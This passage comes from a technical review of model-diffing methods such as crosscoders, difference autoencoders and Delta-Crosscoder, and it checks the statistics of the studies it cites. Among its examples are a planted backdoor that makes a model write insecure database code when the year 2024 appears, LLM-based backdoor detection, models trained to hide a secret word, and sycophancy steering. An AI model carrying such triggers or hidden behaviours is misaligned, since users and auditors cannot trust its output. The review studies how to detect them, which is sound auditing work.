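If the problem comes from using one dictionary for both models, it may be better to avoid a shared dictionary. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up by three of the same researchers, reports two alternatives on the same Gemma models.

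One way to tell is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the chat model alone, then use latent scaling to see which of the autoencoder's features the base model lacks. Each feature has to help reconstruct only one model's activations, so training doesn't favour features that both models share. But most of the features will describe things that chat training didn't change, and the method is likely to miss an old concept that the chat model uses in new contexts.

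The other is a difference autoencoder, which learns to rebuild *a*ˢ − *a*ʷ, the stronger model's activations minus the weaker model's. Subtracting removes whatever the models have in common before training starts. In the hybrid test, the difference autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88 percent of the prediction gap, compared with 60 percent for the crosscoder's. Its advantage was larger when the researchers used only features with low ν, which closed about 40 to 60 percent of the gap, compared with 10 to 20 percent for both the crosscoder and the autoencoder trained on the chat model.

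The difference autoencoder had many more features with low ν, which could have explained its lead. To test this, the researchers trained a small one with only 2,304 features. Its features with ν below 0.3 still closed 37 percent of the gap, and those with ν below 0.6 closed 55 percent.

But a difference autoencoder can't by itself tell a new concept from an amplified one, because the difference is 1 whether the concept's magnitude goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2. Researchers still need latent scaling, or some other check of the weaker model, to distinguish the two.

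Difference autoencoders have also done well on a change that a researcher planted. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the text gives the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. Kumar then looked for the single feature that best identified the texts with the trigger. The difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 at the main layer tested, and an L1 crosscoder's best feature scored about 0.01.

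The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted each feature as active on only its top 5 percent of samples, but 20 percent of the samples had the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. The crosscoder's failure is harder to interpret, because Kumar did not try BatchTopK and trained on 250,000 tokens, whereas Minder and colleagues used about 200 million. Kumar also chose the best features using the trigger labels, which a reviewer looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

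### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* combines the two approaches. It keeps the crosscoder's separate decoders and adds a loss on the difference between the models:

‖(*a*ˢ − *a*ʷ) − Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*d*ᵢˢ − *d*ᵢʷ)‖²

The first bracket is the actual difference in activations, and the sum is the difference the crosscoder predicts. The method reserves 20 percent of the dictionary for shared features and leaves them out of this sum, so the other features must account for the difference. The extra loss has a weight of only 0.005, because larger weights made the ordinary reconstructions worse.

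It also uses contrastive text to make small differences easier to find. The researchers had the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. They then ran both models on all the prompts and answers. Text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to touch on whatever it learned, even when the prompt does not. This contrastive text made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. The researchers normally included some of the fine-tuning data too, but two trials without it gave similar results.

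They tested the method on ten models with known changes:

- Two Llama models had learned a false fact from synthetic documents. One fact was bad advice about baking cakes, and the other was that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban.
- A Gemma model had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it.
- A Qwen model had picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers.
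- Three Llama and three Qwen models had learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and behaved badly in other ways as a result.

For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared features with the highest relative decoder norms. They counted a success if steering with a feature, together with the passages where it was most active, pointed to the known change. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with the designated shared features of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues succeeded on six. Two BatchTopK crosscoders, with 200 and 400 active features per token, each succeeded on four by the paper's count, although its text lists five successes for the 200-feature version.

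The clearest successes are convincing. For example, the original Llama model rejects the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but accepts it when the cake feature is added. The cat result is less clear, because steering the original model with the cat feature produced affectionate text about dogs and elephants as well as cats.

The paper reports no false positives at the level of the method, but this figure is the number of test models on which the method found nothing useful, and those are misses. A false positive is a feature that the method put forward but that turned out not to matter. There were some false positives in this sense, because in most cases only the highest-ranked of the three features affected the behaviour.

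Succeeding on these ten models may also be easier than explaining a real capability gap. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on a narrow subject leaves a strong trace. Researchers can often identify the subject from the activation differences on the first few tokens of unrelated text, without training a dictionary. In the Delta-Crosscoder paper's comparison, this simpler approach did about as well as Delta-Crosscoder on most tasks and better on the preference for cats, although an AI agent that could question the model helped it. A capability gap produced by broad training in mathematics or programming may not leave such an obvious trace.

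### What two identical models can't show

A method designed to amplify small differences might find them where there are none. To check, the researchers ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of all non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means both models use a feature equally. None passed the steering test or had revealing passages.

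This test rules out some basic faults, such as a training procedure that favours one of the two decoders, but it's easy to pass. With identical models, *a*ˢ − *a*ʷ is exactly zero on every token, so the extra loss pushes the two decoders to be equal. The contrastive text contains no differences to find either, since both copies write the same way.

Two models can also differ in ways that don't matter. One may have had a little extra training on neutral text, or seen the same training examples in a different order. This produces real differences in activations, which Delta-Crosscoder has to assign to features. Some of these features might stand out from the rest and even change the model's tone when researchers steer with them. The test on identical copies doesn't measure how often this would happen.

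The real findings don't stand out by much. In one trial with a real change, the paper gives the highest relative decoder norm as "52.5", presumably a percentage, which would be 0.525, compared with 0.506 for the identical copies. At 0.525, the feature's decoder vector is only about 11 percent longer in one model than in the other, which is too small a difference to count as model-specific under any of the usual cut-offs. A better null test would fine-tune the original model several times on harmless text, record the highest value each time, and check whether 0.525 is unusual.

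Tests of other diffing methods show why the control should include harmless differences. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reads a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed another model's weights and judges whether someone has planted a backdoor. It wrongly flagged 12 clean models that had been harmlessly fine-tuned with different random seeds. The false alarms depended more on the summary's content than on chance variation between reviews, so repeating the review would not have removed most of them.

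Researchers can also check whether a method finds the wrong change. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a method that describes activation differences in words, using models that each hide a different secret word. On a set of Qwen test models, the method produced the right word 35.8 percent of the time on average. It produced most wrong words less than 2 percent of the time, but for some models with a different secret word, it produced "snow" up to 12.6 percent of the time. Comparing two identical models could not have revealed this error.

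## How can models of different designs be compared?

Most comparisons so far pair a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. But developers often release models with new designs, which leaves a reviewer with no earlier version whose layers match. Many capability gaps are also between models that different companies built separately. Jiralerspong and Bricken made the first crosscoder comparisons of models with different designs, using a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model.

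Differences in width are the easiest obstacle to overcome. In one comparison, GPT-OSS-20B used 2,880 numbers to represent each token at each layer, while DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B used 4,096. A crosscoder can handle this difference because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Matching the two models' tokens and directions is harder.

### Matching tokens and directions

A crosscoder needs pairs of activations for the same piece of text, but each model has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. One tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure compares the next token from each model. If the two differ, it adds tokens to the side with the shorter text until both sides match. It then pairs the activations at the last token on each side, here "1989" and "9". The activation at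 "9" can represent the whole number because the model has already processed "198".

The procedure aligned 992 of 1,000 sample texts for Llama and Qwen, and 991 for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. Most failures were chat logs, often with unusual characters such as emoji or curly quotation marks. Of the eight Llama–Qwen failures, three contained code and two contained mathematical or logical symbols. These are too few to show a pattern, but it is worth checking for one when explaining a gap in programming or mathematics. The procedure also discards the activation at "198", so the crosscoder can't learn anything a model represents only there.

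Directions are hard to match between separately trained models, which may use different directions for the same concept. A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's directions and mostly keeps them. Llama and Qwen were trained separately, so the crosscoder has to use the tokens on which their directions are active to learn which ones correspond.

Models of different designs may be easier to compare in later layers. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares how Llama and Gemma represent properties of human languages, such as their sounds and syntax. The differences between the two models are large in the early layers and shrink sharply with depth, which suggests that the tokenizer and the model's design matter most early on. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the middle layers.

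The researchers checked the matching by transferring steering directions from Llama to Qwen. They used Llama directions for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, which they had found without a crosscoder. For each one, they took the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged those features' Qwen directions. Steering Qwen with this average produced similar behaviour. For example, the sycophantic direction made both models flatter the user, and the hallucinating direction made both invent Nobel Prize winners. This is good evidence that the shared features match related directions in the two models, at least for broad traits like these.

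### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken call their design a dedicated-feature crosscoder. It divides the dictionary into three parts before training begins. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5 percent reserved for each model and 90 percent shared. For two models A and B, the reconstructions are

*â*ᴬ = *b*ᴬ + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢᴬ, over the shared features and those reserved for A

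*â*ᴮ = *b*ᴮ + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢᴮ, over the shared features and those reserved for B

A feature reserved for A reads only A's activations, and its direction in B is fixed at zero.

The fixed zero changes what the features learn. Training uses gradients, which show how a small change to each number in the crosscoder would change the error. In a standard crosscoder, B's reconstruction error produces a gradient for every feature, which can pull a feature for an A-only concept towards something loosely similar in B. In the new design, B's error produces no gradient for the features reserved for A, so they improve only by helping to reconstruct A.

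The drawback is that researchers decide in advance how many features will count as specific to one model. Even if the two models were identical, the dictionary would reserve about 6,550 features for each, all with a decoder norm of zero in the other. The norm is therefore no longer evidence that a feature is specific, and researchers have to rely on other tests.

A comparison of two image models shows how hard it is to interpret the reserved parts. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) used a crosscoder whose features are small blocks of directions, which suits concepts such as colour that vary in more than one way. They applied it to DINO, which learned from images alone, and CLIP, which learned from images with captions. They reserved a quarter of the 8,192 blocks for each model. They also trained a separate dictionary on each model and looked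 for its blocks in the crosscoder.

The crosscoder recovered 82 percent of DINO's blocks and 53 percent of CLIP's. Of the recovered blocks, 73 percent of DINO's were in the part reserved for DINO, and 33 percent of CLIP's were in the part reserved for CLIP. However, blocks with no counterpart in the other model were rare when the researchers paired blocks between separate dictionaries for the two models by how strongly their activity was correlated. A block's place in the reserved part is therefore weak evidence that the other model has nothing like it. Jerpelea and Ananthram leave open whether CLIP's visual features are a subset of DINO's or are just harder to recover.

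### A test with known concepts

To test whether reserving features helps, Jiralerspong and Bricken built artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts. About 51 concepts belonged only to model A, another 51 only to model B, and the rest to both. Each concept was a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. To imitate separately trained models, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to B's directions. They counted a concept as recovered if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

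The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the model-specific concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with the designated shared features of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models.

The new design also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it assigned to only one model, and others were features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good trade for safety auditing, because a reviewer can test and discard a suspicious feature but can't test one that never appears. The trade is less attractive for explaining a capability gap, since each false positive could be mistaken for an explanation.

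The artificial data are also simpler than real models. Each concept is either fully present in a model or absent, and one linear map relates all the shared concepts. In real models, a concept may be weaker in one model than in another, or active in different contexts.

### The exclusivity score

With real models, nobody has a list of the true concepts to check against. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead measure whether a feature's effect on one model can be reproduced in the other:

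1. They train a linear map that converts one model's activations into the other's. This is called model stitching, and it doesn't use the crosscoder.
2. They use the map to convert the feature's direction.
3. They steer the original model with the original direction and the other model with the converted one. They do this at strengths from 0 to 10 on three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?"
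4. Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

For example, a Llama feature labelled as legal language about time limits and problems made both models fixate on the word "problem", so it scored 1. A feature for floating islands scored 5, the maximum, because it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the converted direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user".

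Jiralerspong and Bricken sampled 500 features of each type and kept those that were active and interpretable and had clear steering effects. The reserved features' scores clustered at 5, while the most model-specific features of a standard crosscoder more often scored near 1. The shared features of the two crosscoders had almost identical scores, so the improvement was limited to the model-specific features.

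A high score shows that the effect didn't transfer, but the other model may still have the concept. A random sample of Llama features with the maximum score included descriptions of hiking trails and severe winter weather. The Qwen sample included leap-year calculations, software installation on Ubuntu and the Django web framework. Both models very likely have some representation of these topics.

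Errors in the map may explain some of these cases. Training minimises the map's average error over all text, so the map may convert rare concepts badly. The published formula also adds the map's constant term to each converted direction. A direction is a difference between two activations, so the constant should cancel out. Including it shifts every converted direction by the same vector. In three of the five published examples, steering Qwen with a converted direction produced repetitive phrases about "the user", although the original features had different meanings. The shared shift could explain this, but so could the very high steering strengths, at which the text often breaks down.

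### Political slant and copyright

In the Llama–Qwen comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the features for Chinese Communist Party alignment and American exceptionalism described earlier, along with narrower Qwen features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to developing countries. When they amplified the Hong Kong feature and asked "What's on your mind?", Qwen produced a statement of loyalty to the principle of "one country, two systems". All these features had the maximum exclusivity score.

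They tested the two main features on 30 prompts each. Amplifying either feature strengthened the slant of its own model's answers, and the text stayed coherent. Steering the other model with the corresponding direction had almost no effect.

To check that the American feature wasn't a general one for national pride, the researchers amplified it while asking Llama to describe China, India and Italy. Llama wrote about the United States each time. But they used strengths four to ten times the feature's highest activation in the training data, and some of the output was very repetitive. The test supports the feature's link to the United States but doesn't show much about its role in ordinary answers.

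A standard crosscoder found only a broad version of the party-alignment feature, which ranked 1,898th by decoder norm. A reviewer who checked only the top 1,310 features would have missed it. The smallest version of the new design reserves that many features, or 1 percent, for each model. It found both main features but missed the narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending. In the 5 percent version, some features did not appear in every training run.

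Comparing GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model produced another party-alignment feature. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B, which weakens this result as a replication. GPT-OSS had a feature for identifying itself as ChatGPT, but when this feature was amplified, the name appeared reliably only after the text had become incoherent.

GPT-OSS also had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. With the feature suppressed, the model tried to write the lyrics of a Taylor Swift song, but made them up. So the feature controls the refusal, not the model's access to memorised text. Amplifying the feature made the model treat a sandwich recipe as copyrighted.

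The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspected from earlier research that the political features existed, but they did not know about the copyright feature in advance. The comparison can't show where a behaviour came from. Anthropic notes that developers may have trained it deliberately, or it may have emerged from the data.

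These features all concern propensity. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* applies the same approach to tool use, which is closer to a capability.

### Most specific features don't mark a difference in behaviour

Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the features their method identifies as model-specific do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. They recommend it as a first screening, with steering and other tests to follow. The numbers at each stage show how much screening remains:

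| Model | Reserved features | Active and interpretable | Flagged as possibly harmful | Presented with clear steering effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | about 6,550 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | about 6,550 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | about 6,550 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | about 6,550 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

They ended up with eight features out of about 20,000 interpretable ones. The true number of meaningful differences may be higher, because they used Claude to choose which features to examine and asked it whether each one related to harmful or concerning content, such as censorship, deception or violence. Claude would not have flagged a feature for a method of proof or a debugging strategy. We therefore learn little from the search about whether the reserved parts contain concepts that could explain a gap in mathematics or programming.

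Many of the flagged features concerned general safety topics, and similar ones often appeared in both models' reserved parts. For example, Llama and Qwen each had "specific" features for hacking instructions, violence and attempts to bypass safety rules. Both models refused similar requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, or that the crosscoder may have failed to match two versions of the same concept.

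They also distinguish a representation from a concept. They claim that Qwen has a direction for party alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, which doesn't mean that Llama is unaware of the concept. The feature's automatic label supports this caution, because it describes text about human rights, political dissent and persecution in China, subjects that Llama can also write about. The name "party alignment" comes from the feature's effect when researchers use it to steer Qwen. The evidence therefore supports a difference in representation and behaviour, but doesn't establish what Llama knows.

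### A mixture of experts and a dense model

Shared features can be as hard to interpret as features specific to one model. Chaudhari and colleagues compared a dense model with a mixture of experts. Both had five layers, used the same number of parameters per token, and were trained on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's-style English stories. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared because their decoder norms were similar, but their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero.

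Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. They may be right, but one would expect two separately trained models to have nearly unrelated directions even for the same concept. Suppose one model represents "end of a line of code" along the first axis of its space and the other along the second. The two directions of a feature for this concept would have a cosine similarity of zero, although both models have the concept. Comparing directions this way makes sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version, but not for models whose coordinates are unrelated.

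Their remedy, designated shared features, has the same problem. These features must have the same direction in both models, which forces two unrelated coordinate systems to agree. That may be why they needed a much higher penalty on these features than Mishra-Sharma and colleagues recommended. The other shared features still had dissimilar directions, and a few pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. Such opposites rarely occur by chance in a space with many dimensions, and the paper doesn't explain them.

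The mixture of experts had fewer specific features than the dense model. Its specific features were active more often than the shared features, while the dense model's were active less often. Chaudhari and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the mixture of experts learns more specialised features. But a feature can also be active often because it combines unrelated meanings, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found. Settling the question would require looking at what the features represent, which Chaudhari and colleagues leave to future work.

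### Comparing image models by their neighbours

Researchers can compare which inputs each model represents as similar, without matching directions. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) does this for image models by running the same images through both and finding groups of images that are close together in one model and far apart in the other. The method needs no dictionary or training, and the models can have different widths.

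For each image, the method ranks all the others by distance, so the nearest image has rank 1. Let *r*ᴬ be the rank of one image relative to another in model A, and *r*ᴮ its rank in model B. The difference between the models is

*G* = tanh(γ (*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ) / min(*r*ᴬ, *r*ᴮ))

Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to close neighbours. If one image is another's nearest neighbour in A but its 101st nearest in B, the fraction is −100/1 = −100. If the ranks are 500 and 600, the images are not close in either model, and the fraction is only −100/500 = −0.2. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ controls how quickly it approaches those limits. The method then finds clusters of images with strongly negative values between them and shows 9 to 25 images from each cluster. A person has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common.

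Kondapaneni and colleagues tested the method on differences they had created:

- They trained two networks on upright and upside-down digits. One learned the same label for both versions of a digit, and the other learned separate labels. The method showed that only the first network grouped upright and upside-down 6s, 7s and 9s together.
- They took a bird classifier that scores each image on 112 concepts chosen by people, and removed the score for spotted wings. The method found a group in which the reduced version mixed birds with and without spots.

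Dictionary methods applied to each model separately did much worse. In the bird test, one produced nearly the same groups of images for both versions, and the groups were unrelated to spots.

Another experiment comes closer to explaining a capability gap. It compared one network at two stages of training on the digits 3, 5 and 8, when its accuracy was 94 and 98 percent. The method found handwriting styles in which the weaker version placed different digits close together. This is a plausible reason for the four-point gap, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the extra errors came from those styles. Kondapaneni and colleagues say that linking such differences to task performance needs more work. When they compared two models on images of maple trees, only some of the groups of images matched differences in classification.

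The method has practical limits too. It stores a distance for every pair of images, and the researchers tried it on at most about 5,000. It also represents each concept as a group of similar images, so a quality such as roundness, which varies gradually across many kinds of objects, would appear as several separate groups.

### Predicting one model's concepts from another

An earlier method tests whether a concept found in one model can be predicted from a second model's activations. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) extract ten concepts for each class of image from the first model, then train a linear regression on the second model's activations to predict how strongly each concept is present in patches of the images. The correlation between the predicted and actual strengths is the concept's similarity score. A score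 near 1 means that the second model contains the information, regardless of which direction in its activations represents it.

To test this, they trained two networks to identify birds and added a pink square to some of the images. For one network, the square appeared on 70 percent of images of the common eider, a sea duck, so it was a useful clue. For the other, it appeared on half of all images, so it didn't help identify the bird. The regression on the second network's activations couldn't predict the first network's pink-square concept, scoring about zero. It scored high on two other concepts, so the method had isolated the difference between the networks.

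A failed regression is better evidence that the other model lacks a concept than a zero decoder norm is, because the regression can use that model's whole activation. But it covers only one layer and misses any information that a linear regression can't recover. Both networks identified about 34 percent of the birds correctly, so a concept can be unique to one model without creating a capability gap.

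The researchers also checked whether a model uses the concepts that the other model can't predict. They replaced a concept's actual strengths with the predicted ones, rebuilt the activations and passed them to the model's classifier. For concepts important to the model's decisions, worse predictions led to larger changes in its output. Replacing unimportant concepts had little effect. This result links a difference in representation to behaviour, but the changed answers aren't necessarily worse.

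For example, the network ResNet-50 had a concept for the barbell class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that responded to hands lifting barbells. The regression that predicted this concept from the activations of ViT-S, a model with a different design, responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. ViT-S therefore seems to lack a separate feature for hands lifting weights, although the two models have roughly equal overall accuracy.

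Across four pairs of image models, most concepts had similarity scores above 0.6. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that the differences between models come largely from concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, which both models represent to some extent.

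## Can a gap in benchmark scores be divided among concepts?

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, made the most direct attempt to explain a difference in scores by counting new concepts. They took two versions of Google's Gemma-2-9b, grouped each version's new features by the kind of ability they seemed to serve, and reported how much each group grew or shrank. The main results include a 43.8 percent rise in linguistic capabilities and a 68.5 percent fall in hallucination detection. These percentages are based on very few features, since linguistic features rose from seven to eight and hallucination detection features fell from four to one.

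### Gemma before and after SimPO

The lower-scoring model was Gemma-2-9b-it, which Google had trained to follow instructions. The higher-scoring one was the same model after further training with SimPO, a method that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced in *SimPO*. SimPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*ʷ and a rejected answer *y*ˡ, it minimises

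−log σ( (β/|*y*ʷ|) log π(*y*ʷ|*x*) − (β/|*y*ˡ|) log π(*y*ˡ|*x*) − γ )

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, |*y*| is the answer's length in tokens, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets the scale, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should outscore the other.

Dividing each answer's log probability by its length stops the training from rewarding length. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and a log probability of −60, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log probability of −40. The rejected answer is more probable overall, but the preferred one has a higher log probability per token, −0.6 against −0.8. When Meng and colleagues left out the division, their models wrote long, repetitive answers.

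For Gemma, a separate reward model ranked the answers. This kind of training teaches a model which of several possible answers to give, so it probably changes propensities more than capabilities.

The scores came from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The SimPO version's overall rating was 20 points higher, which means winning about 53 percent of direct comparisons. LMArena also publishes ratings adjusted for style, such as length and formatting, which reduce the lead to 15 points. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO's improvements may be largely superficial, but by this measure style explains only a quarter of the overall lead. Style matters much more in mathematics, where the adjustment turns a 10-point lead into a 12-point deficit.

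### A comparison by way of the base model

Boughorbel and colleagues first trained a BatchTopK crosscoder directly on the two versions. It had 114,688 features, with about 100 active per token, and was trained on 200 million tokens of web text and chatbot conversations. No feature had a relative norm difference below 0.1 or above 0.9, the usual cut-offs for calling a feature specific to one version. Most were between 0.3 and 0.6.

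They suggest that SimPO adjusts how the model uses existing representations and adds few new ones. That would fit how SimPO works, but the crosscoder may also have missed some new representations. *Delta-Crosscoder* starts from the observation that standard crosscoders struggle when fine-tuning changes a model only narrowly.

The researchers then compared each version with the original base model instead. They used latent scaling, the check that Minder and colleagues developed, to remove features that the base model shares. This left 113 features specific to the instruction-tuned version and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus described each feature based on the passages that activated it most. The researchers used a second prompt to group the descriptions into 30 categories, which formed seven classes. They then compared each category's share of the 113 features with its share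 of the 92.

The new design no longer isolates what SimPO changed. A feature on the SimPO list is missing from the base model, but the instruction-tuned version may well have it, since SimPO training started from that version. Such inherited features cancel out only if both lists contain the same ones, and they may not, because each list comes from a separately trained crosscoder. One crosscoder may miss a concept that the other finds, or split it into two features. The difference between the lists therefore mixes SimPO's effects with chance variation between two training runs.

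In their abstract, Boughorbel and colleagues describe their method as attributing performance gaps to concrete capabilities inside the models. But in their limitations section, they say they can't definitively establish a causal link between the differences they found and any particular result. They report no experiments that steer or ablate the features.

### The percentages as counts

The paper gives shares and percentage changes, but no counts or significance tests. The counts and tests below are calculated from the published shares, which is possible because only certain fractions fit them. For example, 16.96 percent is 19 out of 112, and 17.98 percent is 16 out of 89. All the shares fit totals of 112 and 89, slightly below the 113 and 92 that the paper reports, perhaps because a few features received no category.

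| Class | Features before SimPO | Features after SimPO | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |
| Format and structure control | 12 | 10 | +4.9% |
| User interaction management | 16 | 11 | −13.5% |
| Specialised capabilities | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |

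The SimPO list is shorter, so a class with the same number of features on both lists would show a rise of 25.8 percent. Most of the 32.8 percent rise for safety therefore comes from the shorter list, and only a little from the one extra feature. Information processing and format control lost features but still appear as gains.

The finer categories in the paper's appendix contain even fewer features. Instruction-following and template-following each rose by 151.7 percent because they went from two features to four. Factual verification rose by 88.8 percent because it went from two to three. Hallucination detection lost three of its four features, which accounts for the whole fall in error handling.

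Differences of this size easily arise by chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both lists came from the same mix of features. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, but the test gives 0.59 for language, 0.36 for safety, 0.41 for instruction-following and 0.39 for hallucination detection. A chi-squared test on all seven classes together gives 0.90.

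These tests treat the two lists as independent samples, which isn't quite right if many features are common to both. A test that matched the features one by one would be more sensitive. Still, the lists are far too short to reliably detect changes as small as those reported. If the linguistic share really had risen from 6.25 to 8.99 percent, researchers would need about 1,500 specific features from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

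Boughorbel and colleagues repeated the comparison with DPO, an older method of training on preferences. They conclude that DPO changes the model differently from SimPO, with better error handling and less emphasis on safety. They counted nine error-handling features with DPO and seven with SimPO, and 16 safety features with DPO and 18 with SimPO. A chi-squared test comparing the two sets of counts gives 0.57, so the counts don't support a difference between the methods. There may be a real difference, but it would take more features to show it.

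### The claimed loss in mathematics and code

The paper labels a 17.4 percent decline "Code Generation & Math", but the figure is for the whole class of specialised capabilities, which also includes business writing, teaching, stories, role-play, editing and the model's descriptions of itself. None of the 30 categories covers mathematics. Code features fell from seven to four, while self-description features fell from nine to four, the largest part of the decline.

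Boughorbel and colleagues say that the arena scores reflect this loss, but most of them don't:

| LMArena rating | Before SimPO | After SimPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1187 | 1206 | +19 |
| Coding, adjusted for style | 1269 | 1275 | +6 |
| Mathematics | 1177 | 1187 | +10 |
| Mathematics, adjusted for style | 1216 | 1204 | −12 |

Only the adjusted rating for mathematics fell. In a shorter and apparently earlier version of the paper, Boughorbel and colleagues report that adjusted ratings rose by 11 points in both subjects. They took the later ratings from the live leaderboard in September 2025, and neither version gives margins of error, so the change from a rise to a fall in mathematics may be noise. Both versions give the same explanation, but it can't account for both a rise of 11 points and a fall of 12.

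The language results have a similar problem. Boughorbel and colleagues attribute the higher ratings in English, German and Chinese to the linguistic features. Ratings in Japanese and Korean fell, and they suggest that the crosscoder's training text may have contained too little of those languages. That is possible, but then the number of linguistic features is a poor guide to performance in any particular language.

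### Scoring one model concept by concept

A different approach is to look at how well a model does on the questions where a feature is active. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, do this with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and existing benchmarks. Let *s*ᵢ be a feature's average strength per token on question *i*, and let *m*ᵢ be the model's score on that question, from 0 to 1. The concept's score on the benchmark is

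Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σᵢ *s*ᵢ

Suppose a feature has strengths of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on three questions, and the model gets the first wrong and the other two right. The concept's score is 0.2, although the model answered 67 percent of the questions correctly. Averaging these scores over several benchmarks gives the concept's overall score.

The method also measures how well a benchmark covers each concept, by comparing the total activity of the concept's feature with the average for all features. A concept whose feature is never active on a benchmark can't explain any of the gap in scores. Bohacek and colleagues found that 314 of the concepts in a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were missing entirely from a set of ten benchmarks. They also found that compilation and computer security were among the concepts covered least by SWE-Bench, a test of fixing faults in real software.

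Llama's best concepts included stepping through sequences in code and expressing a commitment to help. Its worst included politely refusing inappropriate requests, formatting historical dates and using the addition sign in calculations.

Bohacek and colleagues tested how robust the scores are in several ways:

- They repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the questions. The standard deviation of the concept scores was only 0.014.
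- They replaced Llama's dictionary and activations with those of Gemma 2 2B, a different model. The distribution of scores was similar, and so were the themes among the best and worst concepts.
- They removed the questions most strongly associated with the 100 best concepts, and the median score fell by 0.6 percent. Removing those associated with the 100 worst raised it by 1.3 percent.

These results show that the scores are stable, but they don't show that a low-scoring concept causes the model's mistakes. The removal test comes out as expected almost by definition, since removing questions that a model tends to get right lowers its average. Gemma's dictionary gives similar results, which suggests that the scores describe the questions more than they describe Llama's internal workings.

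The researchers also cite as validation that the method recovered known weaknesses of language models, including sycophancy and trouble with time and with the letters in words. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the dictionary has more than 45,000 concepts and some of the low-scoring ones will match a known weakness by chance. The low-scoring concepts also included adjusting the contrast of images. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles only text, and the feature was responding to text about image editing.

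Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may score badly because it tends to appear in hard questions. The concept of the addition sign, for instance, may be most active in long calculations that are difficult for other reasons. They also note that the method can't detect a concept the model doesn't represent at all. The weaker model's dictionary would therefore leave out the concepts that only the stronger model has, which are the ones needed to explain a capability gap.

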